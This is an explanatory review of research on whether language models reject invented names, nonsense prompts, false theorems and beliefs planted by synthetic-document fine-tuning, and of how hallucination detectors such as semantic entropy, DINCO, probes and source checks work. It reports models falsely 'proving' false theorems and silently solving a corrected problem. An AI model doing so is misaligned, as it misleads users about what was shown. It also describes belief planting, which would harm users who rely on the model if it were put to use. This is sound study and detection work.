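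## Do models reject false premises, invented names and planted falsehoods?

Training for coherence works on beliefs a model already has, but false claims also come from outside the model. A user may ask about a species that doesn't exist or request a proof of a false theorem, and a developer may train a model on documents that present a falsehood as fact. A conflict between such a claim and the model's knowledge is a reason to reject the claim, but this helps only if the model has the relevant knowledge and uses it.

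### Invented names

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked 57 models about 200 bacteria that don't exist. The names ranged from pairs of English words ("Amber Field") to a real genus followed by an invented species name ("Mycobacterium ferrum"). The models' instructions were to rate how much is known about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the name did not belong to a recognised bacterium.

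In 33.6 per cent of the 11,399 replies, the model rated its knowledge of the invented species instead of answering "NA". The rate varied from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 92 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular model and depends heavily on the choice of models, which were all released between 2023 and 2025.

These replies treat an invented species as real but don't describe it. Rating knowledge of a nonexistent bacterium as "limited" is a milder error than making up its shape or habitat, so the 33.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how often models invent traits.

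Allowing some weak models to answer "NA" made little difference. Llama 3 8B failed on 98 per cent of the names with the shortest prompt and on 97.5 per cent with a longer prompt that included the "NA" instruction. The rate fell to 74 per cent with a prompt that also defined each rating by criteria such as the number of scientific articles and genome sequences.

A model can also do well on this test without knowing which species exist, because all 200 names were invented and a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score. When Münch and colleagues asked about real species, GPT-5 nano answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models. Some of its success with invented names may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "NA".

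### How a familiar name can produce an invented answer

Language models may have internal features that track whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features were active when a prompt named an athlete, film, city or song that the model could recall facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Strengthening an "unfamiliar" feature made the chat model decline questions about famous people, while strengthening a "familiar" one made it invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

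Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) proposed a fuller account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declines to answer by default. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active for questions in general, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name that doesn't suppress the default. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

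The default can also switch off when it shouldn't. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. They attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall his papers. The mechanism appears to respond mainly to whether the model recognizes a name, rather than whether it knows the answer. These experiments trace a few examples in older models, so they don't show what share of hallucinations arises this way.

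### Nonsensical questions

A question can also use only familiar words and still make no sense, such as "How many litres of loyalty should a shop store for each customer?" Peter Gostev created BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical prompts. According to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, a panel of three models grades each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge that raises problems but still engages with the question, or accepted nonsense.

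The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, every model accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than 70 per cent of the time, and later more than 90 per cent, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique by a little-known author, argues that the test rewards a style of reply as well as the ability to spot nonsense. A model that notices the problem but tries to help anyway gets a lower grade than one that flatly refuses. The critique cites correlations above 0.95 between a model's score and how often it agrees with any of the top scorers, but this is weak evidence. If a top scorer rejects nearly all the prompts, other models will agree with it about as often as they reject prompts, whether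 the test measures style or detection.

The lack of sensible questions is a more serious limitation. A model that rejected everything would get full marks, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell nonsense from an unusual but reasonable question.

### False theorems

A false theorem is harder to recognise than nonsense because it can look like a true one. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5 mini turn them into plausible but false statements. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the statements and discarded poor ones, leaving 504. One original problem was to find all functions on very large integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The altered version was to prove that a nonzero function of this kind exists, although none does.

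GPT-5 "proved" the false statement in 29.0 per cent of cases, the lowest rate among the ten models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2 per cent. Another model classified the replies, and its classifications matched human ones 95 per cent of the time.

Models made fewer of these errors when they could solve the original problem, but they still made them. On questions that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7 per cent of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original and 21.5 per cent when it had solved it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were almost the same, at 43.2 and 42.4 per cent. A small model judged which of the original proofs were correct, and its mistakes could have obscured the difference.

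Telling the models to check a statement before proving it helped, especially DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34.1 percentage points. But most of the improvement across models came from replies that corrected the problem without saying so and solved the intended version. These replies contain no false proof, but a user who doesn't read closely may think the model has proved the original claim.

Selecting replies by the model's own stated confidence helped much less. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 replies from each of two Qwen models and picked the one with the highest or lowest confidence. Picking the least confident reply from the larger model worked best, reducing sycophancy by 6.4 points. When they made it look as though the model itself had proposed the false theorem, sycophancy rose by up to 15.6 points.

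*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder test called BrokenArXiv, which consists of 87 claims from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, altered to be false, for instance by reversing an implication. A model passes if it identifies the claim as false or reports that it can't prove it. The table compares pass rates with scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the statements to be proved are true.

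| Model | False claims not "proved" | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 at the olympiad but falsely claimed a proof more than twice as often, so skill at proving theorems is not enough to prevent false claims of proof. Developer rankings also differ between the tests. Anthropic's models led on nonsensical prompts, but Claude Opus 4.6 tried to prove nearly every false claim. Rejecting one kind of falsehood is therefore poor evidence that a model will reject another. One likely reason for the difference is that a reader can spot much nonsense because its concepts don't belong together, while finding the flaw in a research claim requires working through the mathematics.

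### Training a model to reject false claims

Petrov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples of good replies to false theorems. Its rate of false proofs fell only from 55.6 to 51.0 per cent, while its accuracy on the original problems rose slightly.

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) had more success with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of having it imitate examples. They paired 3,026 true statements from mathematics papers with false versions and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for labelling each statement correctly. They then tested the model, also called Euston, on 200 new true statements and 200 false ones. Some of the figures below are calculated from their reported totals.

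| Reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a false statement false | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| Calls a true statement false | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| Gives no verdict on either kind | 38.0% | 0.25% |

Before training, the model rejected true and false statements equally often, so its verdicts didn't help to tell them apart. The trained model, Euston, rejected false statements much more often, but it also rejected more of the true ones, just over half compared with 38.5 per cent before. Cheng and colleagues describe this increase as a move in the wrong direction. But if we exclude the cases in which the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict, the original model had called about 65 per cent of true statements false, so Euston's verdicts on true statements were more accurate.

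Even so, Euston would be a poor filter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are false. At the rates in the table, Euston would flag 79 of the false statements and about 464 of the 900 true ones, so about 85 per cent of its warnings would be wrong.

On a version of BrokenArXiv that asks models to disprove the claims, Euston's score rose from 40.37 to 86.89 per cent. Cheng and colleagues discount this gain because every claim in that version is false, so a model can score well just by rejecting more claims. On the benchmark's test of sycophancy, the score rose only from 14.55 to 19.47 per cent, which could be due to chance. A model that labels claims correctly may therefore still try to prove false ones when asked.

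The training could also damage the model's general ability. Accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 69.17 to 65.00 per cent, which could be due to chance, but an earlier version trained on less data fell to 40.00 per cent. These results come from a technical report with two authors from the company FLock.io, and nobody appears to have repeated them independently.

### Having the knowledge and not using it

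GPT-5 sometimes "proved" false versions of problems it could solve, so having the relevant ability did not prevent the error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the same kind of failure using facts about scientists. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that broadly fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In the version that gave only the candidates' names, eight model configurations chose the wrong person 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

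The same thing happened with everyday choices. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors as a competition between associations, in which the one more common in the training text can determine the answer even when the prompt supports another. Their mathematical model assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. Taken literally, the decisive fact would then have no influence on which scientist the model favours, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate of only 2.5 per cent. The theory may describe how the errors arise, but it doesn't explain why models usually answer correctly.

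### Planting a falsehood by changing the model

The falsehoods so far have come from the user, but researchers can also change the model's own knowledge. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed single facts stored in a network by rewriting a small part of its weights, a technique known as model editing.

An edit of this kind often fails to update the facts that follow from it. If a model learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also answer that Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny Depp's daughter, is Jack's sister. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested many such consequences in 2023 and found that editing methods failed to update them consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edited model could therefore have incoherent beliefs, giving the new answer to a direct question and the old answers to questions that depended on it.

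Synthetic document fine-tuning plants a falsehood more thoroughly. Researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, including its causes and consequences. A language model turns this description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents, and the researchers train the target model on them. Because the documents are consistent with each other, the model learns the falsehood along with much of what would follow from it.

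### How deeply a model holds a planted belief

A model might repeat a planted claim without using it anywhere else, so Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether the model used the claim in related reasoning, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. They compared three ways of planting 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B: training on documents, a persuasive prompt, and AlphaEdit, a recent model-editing method.

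One planted claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models would apply it in related tasks, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents generally used the false temperature in such tasks, as did models that had it in their prompt. AlphaEdit often planted one aspect of the story but not the rest. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence edits.

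When the researchers told the models to ignore what they had been taught and answer from first principles, models given the falsehood in a prompt often returned to the truth, but models trained on documents containing it mostly did not. The trained models also held their position through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and often cited supporting details from the planted story.

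In a test of six planted falsehoods, letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens also made almost no difference. The model sometimes recalled that 350°F was the usual advice and still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues found that a model rarely reversed a conclusion it reached early in its reasoning.

The researchers used ordinary facts to train a probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones based on the model's activations. For models trained on documents, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. It did much the same for prompted models, although they often gave up the claim when challenged. This probe's result alone therefore doesn't show that a model holds a belief firmly.

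### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

The planting worked less well the more a claim contradicted the model's existing knowledge. It worked well for false claims about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. It also worked for conceivable falsehoods about earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022, and for many subtle technical errors. It was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

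Stricter probes showed a similar pattern. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to pick out the false ones, testing them on subjects absent from the probes' training data. The probes missed all the falsehoods about recent events and three of the five about earlier ones, but they detected the less plausible claims. Detection doesn't prove the model disbelieved a claim, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected traces of this difference.

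Even for the inverse cube law, whether the model rejected the falsehood depended on the question. A model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the error when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law. The law still conflicted with the model's older knowledge, but only some prompts revealed the conflict.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training can also weaken a model's resistance to falsehoods it has never seen. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to ten thousand false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the share of replies that used the fact without citing the prompt as its source rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent. The original model often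 used the false fact too, but nearly always said that it came from the prompt.

The trained model was still easier to talk out of a false fact than a model trained on that fact alone, particularly when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. It also did worse with events after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. So training can easily plant a falsehood when a model has no conflicting knowledge, but even without such knowledge, a model may not present a claim from its prompt as its own knowledge.

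Sutradhar and Roger also measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the network's middle layers. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, these words still surfaced for other falsehoods but not for the planted one. They also asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called "orrenite". Models trained on a single false fact had become worse at telling the two apart, though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had barely changed.

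## How do hallucination detectors work?

A separate detector may catch a falsehood that a model has accepted or made up. It scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination, based on differences between repeated answers, the model's own confidence, activations inside the network, or outside evidence. The first three come from the model itself, so they help only if its behaviour or activations differ in some way when it is wrong.

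### Asking the same question again

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a simple way to detect hallucinations by repeated sampling. It checks each sentence of a model's text against other samples that the model writes from the same prompt. Invented details will probably change between samples, while facts the model has learned will probably stay the same. The method needs only the text of the samples, so it works on models whose probabilities and activations are private. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to compare a sentence with the samples, from matching short word sequences to prompting another language model to judge.

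Comparing exact words would produce many false alarms. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but they differ as strings of text. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, OATML proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. A program asks the same question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

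$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a program asks for a poet's birth year ten times, and seven answers mean 1871, two mean 1884 and one means 1868. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Here are the values for some other splits:

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
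|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy scores the question rather than any particular answer, so the 7–2–1 split has higher entropy than the even split even though its most common answer has more support. The answers 1871 and 1868 both get a score of 0.80, although one had seven votes and the other had one.

Counting answers doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but the standard version uses them. It weights each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less just because they are long. An answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.4 gets a weight of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Suppose two differently worded answers meaning 1871 have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and an answer meaning 1884 has a weight of 0.3. The groups have totals of 1.1 and 0.3. Dividing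 each total by their sum gives shares of 0.79 and 0.21, and an entropy of 0.52. OATML found that counting and weighting performed about equally well.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

OATML puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. A language model judges entailment using both the question and the answers, because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own.

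This step can separate answers that agree or group answers that differ. When OATML asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program split the answers and treated a correct answer as a likely confabulation. In another case, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

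The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, as Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. OATML's program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Suppose it judges that answer A matches B and that B matches C, but not that A matches C. If B comes first, all three join one group and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, C starts its own group and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du instead let each answer belong partly to several groups, and they report more stable scores, especially with few samples.

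### The original results

OATML tested semantic entropy on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for a version of entropy that ignored meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The models date from 2023, and later tests don't always rank the methods in the same order.

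The test counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy is not designed to catch. OATML therefore regards 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The researchers also withheld the passages that some of the datasets supply, because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

Longer texts needed an extra step because a regenerated sentence in a biography may be about the person's family instead of their career, which shows only that the model could have chosen another topic. OATML split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program averaged the entropies for each claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim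 was likely to be true.

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer, even though five sampled answers are usually enough. Part of this computation goes to comparing the answers. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ in meaning.

### Rephrasing the question

A model may repeat a wrong answer to one wording of a question but not to another. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to use this by writing three paraphrases of each question and sampling eight answers to each. They also improved how answers were grouped by combining exact matches, entailment and a numerical measure of similarity, then moving borderline answers between groups if this made the groups more uniform.

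The improvement came mainly from the grouping. On questions without a supporting passage, averaged over two models and two datasets, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77. Rephrasing alone gave 0.76, better grouping alone gave 0.80, and the two together gave 0.83. Once the grouping was better, rephrasing added about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B and almost nothing for Llama 3 8B. So rephrasing may help some models, but generating 24 answers per question is a lot of computation for an uncertain gain.

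When the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, ordinary semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.53. Tong and colleagues say the scores are low because hallucinations are rare in this setting. But rarity alone makes an AUROC less precise without pushing it towards 0.5. The models may tend to repeat the few errors they still make.

### Detecting errors in a single pass

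Sampling is unnecessary if the original answer already contains enough information. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, turn these token entropies into a score. They first collect the entropies of all the tokens in answers known to be correct. For a new answer, they find the average token entropy and the highest one, then work out what fraction of the collected entropies lie below each. The score is the geometric mean of the two fractions:

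$$CES = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

Here F(x) is the fraction of the collected entropies that are no greater than x. If the average is above 80 per cent of them and the maximum is above 98 per cent, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or about 0.89. The score includes the maximum as well as the average because an answer can be fluent and predictable except at the one token that gives an invented date.

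Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions. They report that their score outperformed other methods that use only one answer's probabilities, and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several answers. They also prove that the error rate falls exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies within an answer are independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. It also assumes that hallucinated answers have higher token entropies, so it doesn't cover false answers whose token entropies are low.

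The results of Tong and colleagues may accidentally support the claim about single-pass methods. They list AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.30 for average token entropy, far worse than guessing. Reversing a detector's scores changes its AUROC to one minus the old value, so these would become 0.70 to 0.83. That would match or beat ordinary semantic entropy on all six of their tests, to within 0.001. The most likely explanation is that they scored this baseline backwards. If so, a method that needs much less computation did at least as well as the one they set out to improve.

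### The model's own confidence

An approach that takes less compute is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, which adds roughly one short query. A program can prompt the model to write a percentage, or it can ask "Is this answer correct?" and calculate a credence from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", as Hofweber and colleagues do. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced the second measure, called P(True), in 2022.

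Both numbers tend to cluster near certainty. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) measured P(True) for Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 trivia questions. About 24 per cent of the wrong answers received the highest confidence, as did many of the right ones, so any cut-off that rejected those wrong answers would also have rejected those right ones.

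Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that part of the cause is suggestibility, meaning that a model with little information about a claim is more inclined to accept it after seeing it in the prompt. For example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 per cent confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980, and also to the claim that he was born in 1990. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B rate several rival answers to each question separately. Its total confidence across these answers was typically higher for questions it had answered wrongly. If it had simply been sure of its wrong answers, it should have given their rivals little confidence, as it did when it was right.

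DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) uses a model's incoherent beliefs to correct its confidence in an answer. The model writes several competing answers and rates its confidence in each one in a separate query. A program then adds up the confidences for all the answers, including the original, and divides the original confidence by this total unless the total is below 1. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to its original answer and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to three competing answers. The total is 3, so the corrected confidence is 0.3. If the competing answers each get only 0.02, the total is 0.96 and the confidence stays at 0.9.

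The rivals need to be real alternatives. "Born in 1990" and "born in the year 1990" are the same claim, so counting both would lower the confidence too far. A second model checks which claims entail or contradict each other, and the program gives less weight to duplicates and to claims that could be true alongside the original answer. This check is essential. Without it, the corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.358 on the trivia questions, worse than the 0.240 of the uncorrected P(True). (Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual rate of being right, after grouping answers by confidence.)

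The model must also rate the alternatives separately. If it rated them together, it could make the numbers add up to 1 by arithmetic, and the contradictions that reveal its ignorance would disappear.

Finally, DINCO averages the corrected confidence with the share of new answers that agree with the original. If two of five new answers agree in the example above, the result is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. With five rival answers and five new answers, the method takes about as much compute as sampling ten answers.

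DINCO resembles the repairs that move incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones, but dividing by the total doesn't guarantee a lower error as those repairs do. Suppose exactly one of two claims is true, and a model gives them credences of 1.0 and 0.2. If the first is true, the total squared error is 0.04. Dividing by the total gives 0.83 and 0.17 and raises the error to 0.056, whereas the nearest coherent pair, 0.9 and 0.1, lowers it to 0.02. The case for DINCO therefore depends on experiments and on the assumption that suggestibility inflates the confidence in every rival claim by about the same factor.

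The experiments mostly support it. On the trivia questions, DINCO cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879. Measuring only the agreement among up to 100 fresh answers did not match DINCO's calibration. The next table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
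|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement between ten answers | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Probability of the answer's own text | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO's confidence was much closer to how often the answers were right, but GPT-4.1's probability for its own answer was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When token probabilities were unavailable, DINCO was better calibrated than agreement between answers but had a much lower AUROC, which measures ranking. Filtering answers requires good ranking, while users who read the percentages need good calibration.

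How P(True) compares with sampling also varies. Tong and colleagues found that it beat ordinary semantic entropy on trivia questions for both of their models, with AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.849 against 0.828 and 0.817. OATML's version of P(True) shows the model several sampled answers before asking about one of them, which may make the model less suggestible because it doesn't see the claim in isolation.

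### Judging a question before answering it

A model could also estimate whether it can answer a question before it tries. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to overestimate their ability, so the researchers trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They had each model attempt every training problem five times, then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the results.

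On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's score for these choices rose from 0.51 to 0.80 after training. The score averages the F1 scores for the two options, so a model can't do well by always picking the same one. Agreement between five complete answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75. The trained model wrote only about 151 tokens before choosing, which takes much less computation than solving the problem five times.

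Reinforcement learning left the model's performance on the mathematics problems intact, but when Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned it to output the correct choice directly, it kept only about 13 per cent of its original performance. The method also differs from an ordinary detector in what it assesses. It counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so a correct decision to attempt a problem doesn't mean that the next answer will be right.

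### Probes on internal activations

Probes, the classifiers that Slocum and colleagues used to study planted beliefs, can also detect hallucinations from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so a linear probe adds almost no computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't offer for their commercial models.

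*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes linear probes that predict whether a model's answers to a question would have high or low semantic entropy. The training labels come from sampling answers to many questions, so nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. A trained probe needs one pass instead of five or ten, and can make its prediction even before the model starts to answer. But it still predicts only semantic entropy, so even a perfect probe would miss a wrong answer that the model always repeats.

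*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trained probes to detect factual errors directly. Models wrote long, detailed answers on subjects including biology, history and law. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for every name, date and citation and labelled each one as supported or not. The probes learned to predict these labels for each token as the model writes. Often only part of a phrase reveals the error, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so a name or date gets the highest error score among its tokens.

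The researchers also trained a stronger version that adds a small set of adjustable weights, called LoRA adapters, to the model. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
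| Mathematics problems | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes' training data included long factual answers and trivia, but not the medical or mathematics tests. The probes did as well on medical questions as on general ones. They also did well on mathematics, where answers often had no name or date to check, so they seem to have learned something broader than recognising invented names.

These results look very different from OATML's, in which a classifier trained on activations did worse than semantic entropy, and worse still on unfamiliar types of question. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. OATML used 400 examples per dataset, with one label per answer, whereas Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers, most of them long and with many labels each. The kind of data also mattered. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about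 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

The linear probe did not beat semantic entropy on every test. On mathematics with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.845 and semantic entropy scored 0.852. Token entropy roughly matched or beat semantic entropy on three of the four tests in the table, which is further evidence that sampling several answers isn't always worth the extra computation.

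A probe built on one model could usually detect errors in another model's text almost as well as in the first model's own text, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe has access to the second model's finished text but not to its uncertainty, so it must be using the first model's knowledge or patterns in the text that tend to accompany invented details. Probes on larger models did better, which fits the first explanation, but those probes also had more adjustable weights, which could also explain the improvement.

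Adding adapters changes the model as well as the detector. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalising any change in the model's output probabilities. With a suitable penalty, the smaller Llama model wrote almost exactly as before, and its probe still had an AUROC of 0.890. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network, on the grounds that a weighted sum misses more complicated patterns. It reports better detection than linear probes.

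The best probe on long answers caught only 72 per cent of the invented details when the researchers set it to flag 10 per cent of the correct ones. If a model wrote 1,000 names and dates and invented 100 of them, this probe would flag 72 of the invented ones and 90 of the correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues say it is not yet reliable enough for practical use.

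### Checking claims against sources

Web search, which provided the labels for these probes, can also serve as a detector. A typical program splits a text into claims, searches for sources on each, and tests whether the sources entail the claim. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. The sentence "Ada Lovelace, born in London in 1815, wrote notes on the Analytical Engine" contains at least three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and the notes. If the program finds only a source that confirms the birthplace and year but doesn't mention the notes, it marks the first two claims as supported and the third as unsupported.

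This approach doesn't depend on the model being uncertain, so it can catch the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia even if the model gives that answer every time. But it is too slow to run while the model is writing. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which may require several searches and several queries to a language model. For this reason, they used the approach to train probes.

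They also tested their checker's accuracy by planting 904 factual errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. It found 729 of the errors, or 80.6 per cent, and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged details. At that rate, a page with 40 correct names and dates would get about six false warnings. In a separate test, a person searched the web for 50 details from the models' answers and agreed with the checker on 84 per cent of them.

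The test on Wikipedia passages was probably easier than ordinary use, because the correct facts were certain to be online. When the checker found too little information to decide, Obeso and colleagues counted the detail as a hallucination, so some true but obscure facts may have been mislabelled. This also affects the results for the probes, which were trained and tested on the same kind of labels. An AUROC of 0.905 measures agreement with an imperfect checker, and agreement with the truth could be higher or lower.

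A perfect checker could still misjudge the truth, because it tests only whether a claim is grounded in sources. Suppose a model correctly writes that a minor composer kept bees, but the only record is a letter in a family archive. The checker will find no support for the claim. If the model gives the wrong year for the composer's death, and several websites have copied the same mistake from one another, the checker will find plenty of support for the error. Restricting the search to reliable sources reduces support for false claims but leaves more true claims without a source.

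A summary of a given document should be judged by whether the document supports it, but for a general question about the world, support from a source is only evidence that an answer is true.

The table compares the four families. The costs are approximate and leave out any training.

| Family | Input | What it computes | Extra cost per answer | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Several answers to the same question, sometimes with their probabilities | How much the answers differ in meaning | About ten times the cost of a plain answer for semantic entropy | Confabulations |
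| The model's own confidence | The model's rating of its answer, and of rival answers in DINCO | A probability that the answer is right | One short query, or about ten for DINCO | Answers that the model itself doubts |
| Probes | Activations inside the network | A learned score for each token or answer | Almost none | Errors like those in the training examples |
| Evidence checks | The claims in an answer and outside sources | Whether a source entails each claim | Several searches and queries per claim | Claims without support, including ones the model always repeats |

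## Which errors do hallucination detectors miss?

OATML designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, so the method misses wrong answers that a model repeats every time. This limit matters more if repeated errors are common and other detectors miss them too.

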